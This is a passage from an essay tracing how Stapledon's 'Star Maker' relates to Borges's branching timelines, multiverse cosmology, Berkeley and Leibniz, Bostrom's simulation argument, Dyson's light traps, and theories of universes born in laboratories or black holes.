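The dates fit well. Borges wrote regularly for the Buenos Aires magazine El Hogar, and José Ángel García Landa's bibliography *El Hogar* lists three of his pieces on Stapledon from 1937. He reviewed "Last and First Men" on 23 July and "Star Maker" on 20 August, only months after Stapledon signed the preface, and published a profile of the author on 19 November. The story followed about four years later and is usually dated 1941, though Norman Thomas di Giovanni, who translated the collection as *The Garden of Branching Paths*, says the book came out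 early in 1942.

The wording is also close. Stapledon and Borges both describe, in the same order, someone who meets several alternatives, takes them all, and thereby creates many timelines. Borges read English easily, so he did not need a translation of Stapledon.

Mauricio Molina's essay *Borges y los universos paralelos* (2006) opens with a Spanish version of Stapledon's passage that is even closer to Borges's story. In it, the creature "se enfrentaba con diversas alternativas" (faced various alternatives), the same words Borges's story uses for the man. It also adds that the new universes branch into others in turn, which Borges's scholar says explicitly but Stapledon's sentence does not spell out.

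This version probably comes from the anthology of fantastic literature that Borges edited with Silvina Ocampo and Adolfo Bioy Casares. It includes a fragment of "Star Maker" under the title "Historias universales" (universal histories), a phrase that also occurs in the passage Molina quotes. The book database Author Wars, in *Historias universales*, dates the fragment to 1940, the year of the first edition, while the University of Pittsburgh's index entry *Olaf Stapledon, Historias universales* refers to the 1965 edition. If the earlier date is right, one of the editors probably translated the passage into Spanish before Borges's story appeared. If the fragment was added in 1965, the translator may have been echoing the story, and the shared Spanish words would not show where Borges got the idea.

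Borges had other possible sources. García Landa's bibliography *Multiverse* lists his February 1940 review of a book about the French revolutionary Louis-Auguste Blanqui. Blanqui had argued in 1872 that an infinite universe built from a limited number of elements must repeat itself, so that each person has a double somewhere who makes the choice that person rejected. He described a life that forks repeatedly, with a separate globe for each course. Borges was also interested in odd theories of time, and reviewed two of J. B. Priestley's plays on the subject in late 1937.

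Stapledon very likely influenced the story, though he may not have been its only source. The evidence is much stronger than in Strawson's case, since Borges reviewed the book in print.

Borges also changed the idea by letting separate paths meet again, whereas Stapledon describes only divergence. In Borges's labyrinth, a visitor may arrive at the same house as a friend or as an enemy, depending on the past that led him there. Borges also gives more attention to the moral side. His spy listens to the scholar explain the labyrinth, shoots him, and regrets it afterwards, and the thought of other times in which they are friends does not comfort him.

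Decades later, in his foreword to a Spanish translation of "Star Maker", Borges praised the book as a plausible system of "the plurality of worlds", by which he meant much more than the branching cosmos.

According to the SF Encyclopedia, the story appeared in English in 1948, nine years before Everett's paper. In the essay *Quantum Suicide*, the novelist Andrew Crumey asks whether popular culture took the multiverse from science or the other way round. Everett need not have had a literary source, since he could derive the branches from the equation.

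### Universes with other laws

The series as a whole resembles cosmological theories in which universes have different physical laws. Stapledon varies almost everything. Some creations expand, stay quiet for a long time, and then contract. Gravity may then repel matter instead of attracting it, so that large lumps burst and small ones fly apart. In one of these creations, even the law of entropy is reversed, and energy gradually accumulates on the smallest units of matter instead of spreading out evenly. The narrator comes to suspect that a reversed cosmos of this kind came after ours.

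The best-known modern theory of this type combines inflation with string theory. Many cosmologists think the very early universe went through inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion. In some versions, inflation never stops everywhere at once. It ends in one region, which becomes a "bubble" universe like ours, and continues in the space between the bubbles, where more form. String theory, an attempt at a single theory of all particles and forces, seems to allow an enormous number of stable or nearly stable arrangements, often put at 10⁵⁰⁰, each with its own particles and strengths of forces. Different bubbles could then settle into different arrangements.

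These bubbles differ from one another less than Stapledon's creations do. They all obey the same underlying theory and have some kind of time and space, whereas the Star Maker can make a universe out of rhythm alone. The cosmologist Max Tegmark divides multiverses into four levels. The first three are regions too far away for us to see, bubbles with different constants, and Everett's branches. At the fourth, every consistent mathematical structure exists as a universe. This comes closer to the freedom of the Star Maker, who is limited only by logic, but Tegmark's structures need no creator and do not come in any order.

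Stapledon and the multiverse theorists also explain in opposite ways why the physics of our universe allows life and minds. Physicists have long noticed that if some constants of nature were rather different, there would be no stars or chemistry, and so no observers. Stapledon's Star Maker first decides on the spiritual climax of our cosmos and then works out a physics that will lead to it. Multiverse theorists appeal to selection. If the constants vary from bubble to bubble, most bubbles are probably lifeless, and observers find themselves in one of the exceptions because they could not exist anywhere else. The Star Maker, by contrast, soon loses interest in universes without life.

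The selection argument has one striking success. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg used it to argue that empty space could have only a small energy, since a larger one would have kept galaxies from forming, and that this energy was probably not zero. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of space is accelerating, which fits such an energy. Sceptics answer that one success is not much evidence for universes that nobody can observe. Cosmologists have searched the oldest light in the sky for marks that a collision with another bubble might have left, and have found no convincing trace. String theorists also disagree about whether their theory allows long-lived universes with an energy like ours.

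In 2025 the team behind DESI, a large survey of galaxies, reported hints that the energy accelerating the universe's expansion has been weakening over time. If so, it is not the constant Weinberg had in mind, and the far future is uncertain again. The galaxies might not drift out of one another's reach for ever, and our universe might never break up into Stapledon's separate lumps of rock.

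## Simulated worlds and the making of universes

In some of the Star Maker's early universes, the creatures share no world and have no influence on one another. He stimulates each mind directly, and each responds by conceiving an "illusory but reliable and useful physical world of its own", which it peoples with figments. He then correlates all these private worlds systematically, which Stapledon attributes to the Star Maker's "mathematical genius". Stapledon had much older models for this than the computer simulation it may bring to mind today.

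### A world in every mind

Dainton reads the passage as a brief statement of a view that George Berkeley and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held in different forms around 1700. Both inherited René Descartes's picture of a universe made up of God, matter and immaterial minds. An all-powerful God could produce people's experiences of houses and trees without the material objects that people ordinarily assume cause them, so matter is not needed to explain those experiences. Berkeley and Leibniz therefore kept God and the minds and dropped matter, at least as people usually conceive it. In Dainton's example, one person throws a ball for another to catch. God gives the catcher the right visual experiences at the right moments, and no ball needs to exist outside their minds.

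The two philosophers disagreed about how God keeps the minds' perceptions consistent with one another. Berkeley thought that God continually gives each mind its sensations. Leibniz thought that each mind produces its entire series of perceptions from its own nature, and that God matched the series to one another when he created the minds, so that they agree without further adjustment, as two good clocks do.

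The direct stimulation comes from Berkeley, while the complete lack of influence between creatures sounds like Leibniz. Much later, when the narrator admires the universes with several dimensions of time, he compares them with an earlier experiment in "pre-established harmony", Leibniz's own term. The narrator almost certainly means the private worlds, so for once Stapledon comes close to naming his source.

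Dainton also discusses simulation in *Innocence Lost* (2002), where he distinguishes virtual worlds shared by several minds from those containing only one, whose apparent companions are only part of the simulation. He argues that people having coordinated hallucinations hardly form a community if they cannot affect one another. By this test, Stapledon's creatures are alone, however well their worlds match. This also casts doubt on the ball game. If the catcher sees a ball because the thrower decided to throw one, the thrower has influenced the catcher through God, and Stapledon rules out any influence. If God arranged both experiences in advance, each player is playing alone.

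This is a serious defect by the novel's standards, since the narrator says that the goal in all the creations came to include community. One of the mature universes seems to correct it. That universe also lacks a familiar, systematic physical world, but its inhabitants have company because they flood one another with sensory images, following psychological laws.

### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the modern simulation argument in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our level die out or stall before they gain very advanced technology, almost none of those that gain it run many simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation.

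Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it copied the workings of a brain in enough detail. He estimates that about 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps fifty years each, and that a brain may perform between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Simulating every mind in human history would thus take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could do about 10⁴² operations a second, so it would need at most a millionth of a second. Simulating the surroundings would add little computation, because the simulators have to fill in only the details that somebody observes.

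The rest is counting. Let f be the fraction of civilisations that run simulations of their ancestors, and N the average number that each of these runs. Suppose that every civilisation has the same number of people, H, before it reaches that stage. For each civilisation there are then H real people and, on average, f × N × H simulated ones. H cancels out, which leaves:

share simulated = fN / (fN + 1)

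If one civilisation in a hundred runs simulations (f = 0.01) and each of those runs 1,000 (N = 1,000), then fN is 10 and the share is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Since N could be far larger than 1,000, the share will be close to 100 per cent unless f is extremely small. Bostrom's first two possibilities are the two ways f could be that small.

Bostrom holds that if 91 per cent of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and nothing indicates which group we belong to, we should be 91 per cent confident that we are simulated. He doesn't claim that we are, and in 2003 he thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly equally among the three possibilities.

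In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) reported that the formula did not allow for differences in population between civilisations. Suppose that the one simulating civilisation in a hundred had only a tenth as many people in its past as each of the others. Its 1,000 simulations then contain as many people as 100 ordinary civilisations. The real people number about as many as 99 ordinary civilisations, so the simulated share of all people drops from 91 per cent to about 50.

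Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The first assumes that populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, because an astronomical N will outweigh any smaller difference. The second counts only people at our point in history, such as those born close to the invention of the first fast computer chip. A civilisation that lasts a hundred million years has no more such people than one that lasts a few thousand.

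### How far the likeness goes

Bostrom compares the simulators to gods. They made the world that the simulated people see, can break its laws and watch everything that happens in it. The Star Maker does all this too. He usually sets up a universe and lets it run, but he sometimes breaks his own natural laws or influences his creatures' minds by revelation, and he had planned most of these interventions from the start. The private worlds also resemble what Bostrom calls "me-simulations", in which one conscious person lives among "shadow-people" who only seem to have minds. Bostrom sees little reason to believe that we live in one. There would have to be about 100 billion me-simulations for every full simulation of human history before most simulated people lived in them.

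But the Star Maker has no computer, which affects what his creatures could hope to find. A computer has finite capacity and might have to economise. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists some traces that a simulated universe might show, including the limits of a computational grid, rounding errors and shortcuts that save resources. The Star Maker is limited by logic, his own immaturity and a resistant medium, but not by processing power.

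Bostrom's simulators live in a physical world, and the world they simulate is a small part of what happens there. The Star Maker has a time of his own, but he does not live in a parent universe with planets, laboratories or physical laws.

Dainton also suggests that an immoral programmer in the parent universe might have chosen the pointless suffering in a simulated world, in which case God would not be directly responsible for it. Stapledon's creatures have no such intermediary, since even the evil spirit who torments some of them is part of their maker.

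Bostrom's argument concerns simulations of the simulators' own past, because these would contain people with experiences like ours. The Star Maker has no such past to reconstruct, and he wants each universe to achieve something new.

Finally, Stapledon gives readers no statistical reason to doubt their surroundings. He never suggests that deceived minds outnumber the rest, and the narrator reports that the cosmos containing "the readers and the writer of this book" is not one of those with private worlds. He does hint that matter may be less solid than it looks. In many of the later universes, he says, the physical side is "more patently phantasmal than in our own cosmos", which implies that ours is somewhat phantasmal too. This suggests idealism, the family of views that includes Berkeley's, rather than computer simulation.

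Few serious sources connect the novel with simulation. Metavert's *Olaf Stapledon*, on a popular technology site, makes the connection most clearly, describing the Star Maker as in essence a "Type IV civilization" creating simulated realities. This is an informal label for a civilisation that commands a whole universe, and it fits badly because the Star Maker is a single spirit who existed before any civilisation.

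Bostrom's 2003 paper does not mention Stapledon. His web page *The Simulation Argument* lists many films and novels about simulated worlds. The list omits "Star Maker", but he says it is far from complete. Dainton knew the simulation debate well but does not mention it when he discusses the private worlds in his essay on Stapledon. Other scholars have approached the book as theology. Hall's *Demiurge and Deity* (2023) follows the narrator's search for the cause of existence and for the place of value in it.

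Berkeley is a better link between the novel and the argument. In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton describes him as believing that we all lead virtual lives, which God organises and coordinates. Stapledon's private worlds and the modern simulation debate therefore have a common source in Berkeley, but there is no sign that one led to the other.

Recent objections to the simulation hypothesis mostly concern what a computer can simulate. Some critics hold that consciousness depends on biology or on some physical process that a computer lacks. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that they must specify the missing structure, which a simulation can then include. Others argued in 2025 that undecidable statements in physics mean no algorithm can simulate the universe. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) answers that this would follow only if getting from one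 physical state to the next required solving an undecidable problem, which nobody has shown. Neither objection affects Stapledon's private worlds, because their maker works on minds directly and needs no algorithm.

### Dyson's debt

The influence of "Star Maker" on ideas about cosmic engineering is much better documented, though it comes from another part of the book. Freeman Dyson acknowledged its influence on his 1960 proposal about enclosing stars. The Nation's *Olaf Stapledon's Cosmology of Peace* quotes the relevant passage, in which a galaxy-wide community surrounds every solar system with "a gauze of light traps". The traps catch so much of the escaping light that the whole galaxy grows dim.

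Dyson was interested in detecting aliens rather than designing structures for them. Astronomers had just begun to listen for radio signals, and he asked how they could find aliens that did not want to communicate. A civilisation that uses a lot of energy has to get rid of waste heat, which infrared telescopes can detect. In the Glass Bead interview *The Way of the Pacific*, he explained that he had used the words "artificial biosphere", which readers took to mean a big round ball. He had in mind something more like a swarm of large objects in orbit. The first infrared survey of the sky, about twenty years later, found millions of warm objects. Most were obviously natural, many of them young stars still wrapped in dust, and Dyson concluded that this was not a good way to look for aliens.

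Dyson also said that if the structure had to bear anyone's name, it should be Stapledon's. This was generous, since Stapledon gave the light traps only part of a sentence and the idea of searching for waste heat was Dyson's own. In 2007 Dyson told the anthropologist Kristen Ghodsee, who published the interview as *In Memoriam*, that Stapledon had described only galaxies dimmed by inhabited structures, not a sphere. In his preface, Stapledon credits the scientist J. D. Bernal's "The World, the Flesh, and the Devil" with suggesting some of his ideas about artificial planets.

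The builders of the light traps work inside our own cosmos, rearranging existing matter under laws they did not choose. They do not make universes, so Dyson's acknowledgement is not evidence that the Star Maker's series of universes influenced science.

### Universes from laboratories and black holes

Physicists have also discussed how one universe might produce another. Each of their proposals has an evident starting point in physics, and unless one of these physicists turns out to have credited Stapledon, as Dyson did, the proposals can be compared with the novel but not traced to it.

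In 1990 Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Jemal Guven asked whether somebody could create a universe in a laboratory. In the theory of inflation, a high-energy state called a false vacuum drives the expansion of space. A small bubble of false vacuum would normally grow a little and then collapse into a black hole. A larger one could keep expanding, but Farhi and Guth had found in 1987 that it would have to begin from a singularity, a point of infinite density that no laboratory could produce.

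The 1990 paper explores a way round this. In quantum mechanics, a particle can sometimes "tunnel" through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Farhi, Guth and Guven considered whether a small bubble might tunnel into a larger one of the same mass, which would then inflate into a universe. They ran into mathematical difficulties and had to conjecture a rule for calculating the probability. The rule gave a plausible answer, so the possibility remains open, but nobody knows how to compress matter enough to try it.

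The new universe would expand into its own space without displacing ours. From the laboratory it would look like a tiny black hole, and the connection would soon close. Its makers could not watch it or find out whether anyone lived there. This would defeat the Star Maker's purpose, because he matures as a creator by studying each finished cosmos.

The physicist Lee Smolin proposed in 1992 that universes reproduce without any makers. In Smolin's theory, the matter collapsing inside a black hole bounces before it reaches a singularity and expands again as a separate universe. Dainton quotes Smolin's later description of each black hole as "a bud that leads to a new universe". Each new universe inherits the constants of nature, such as the masses of particles and the strengths of forces, with small random changes. A universe whose constants allow many black holes to form therefore has more descendants,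 and most of them also form many black holes.

If one kind of universe has ten offspring and another has two, and each produces only its own kind, then starting from one of each, the third generation contains 1,000 of the first kind and eight of the second. Smolin concluded that a typical universe should have constants that are nearly ideal for making black holes. Most known black holes come from massive stars, and the chemistry of life also depends on stars, so a universe that is good at making black holes is likely to be suitable for life as a side effect.

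Unlike most theories of many universes, this one makes a prediction that astronomers can check. The lower the maximum mass of a neutron star, the more dying stars become black holes. Smolin at first expected this maximum to be about 1.6 times the mass of the Sun. Astronomers have since found several neutron stars of about two solar masses, which counts against the original prediction, although the physics of such dense matter is uncertain enough to leave some room for revision.

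In 1995, the cosmologist Edward Harrison suggested that advanced beings create universes and give them constants suited to life, perhaps by copying those of their own universe. Some of these universes produce intelligent beings who create more, so universes that support intelligence come to outnumber the rest. Harrison thought this might also explain why people can understand nature, since minds somewhat like ours would have designed it. But the theory has to account for the first intelligent beings in some other way, since no earlier ones could have created their universe.

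Harrison comes closest to Stapledon because his universes have makers with purposes. Unlike Stapledon's universes, however, Harrison's and Smolin's inherit their constants from parent universes. Selection improves the population over many generations, and no individual has to understand the whole process. Harrison's makers may know exactly what they want, but they know only their own universe and can no longer observe the one they have made.

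In the novel, no cosmos produces another, and whatever the next one inherits passes through the Star Maker's mind. He remembers what went wrong, discovers new things to want and reuses principles that worked, as he does in making our cosmos. He can also change everything at once, as when he moves from a universe of tones to one with space, whereas Smolin's universes change their constants only slightly from parent to offspring, so his series resembles an artist's career more than a family tree. Smolin's process favours black holes and Harrison's favours makers of universes, while the Star Maker wants richer and more awakened minds, whether or not they can make anything.

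Clifford D. Simak's story "The Creator", published in the American magazine Marvel Tales in September 1935, presented our universe as an experiment two years before "Star Maker" appeared. A psychologist and a scientist build a machine that takes them out of ordinary space and time, into a laboratory that one of them has seen in dreams. There they meet the being who made our universe in a jar, and three non-human visitors who have escaped from the same universe. Stapledon is unlikely to have taken his series of universes from Simak, since the notes in which he seems to plan it probably date from between 1932 and 1934.

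Simak's version is also closer to Bostrom's simulators and to the laboratory universes, because his creator works in a room outside our universe. The two men walk about in it and start work on a machine to take them home.
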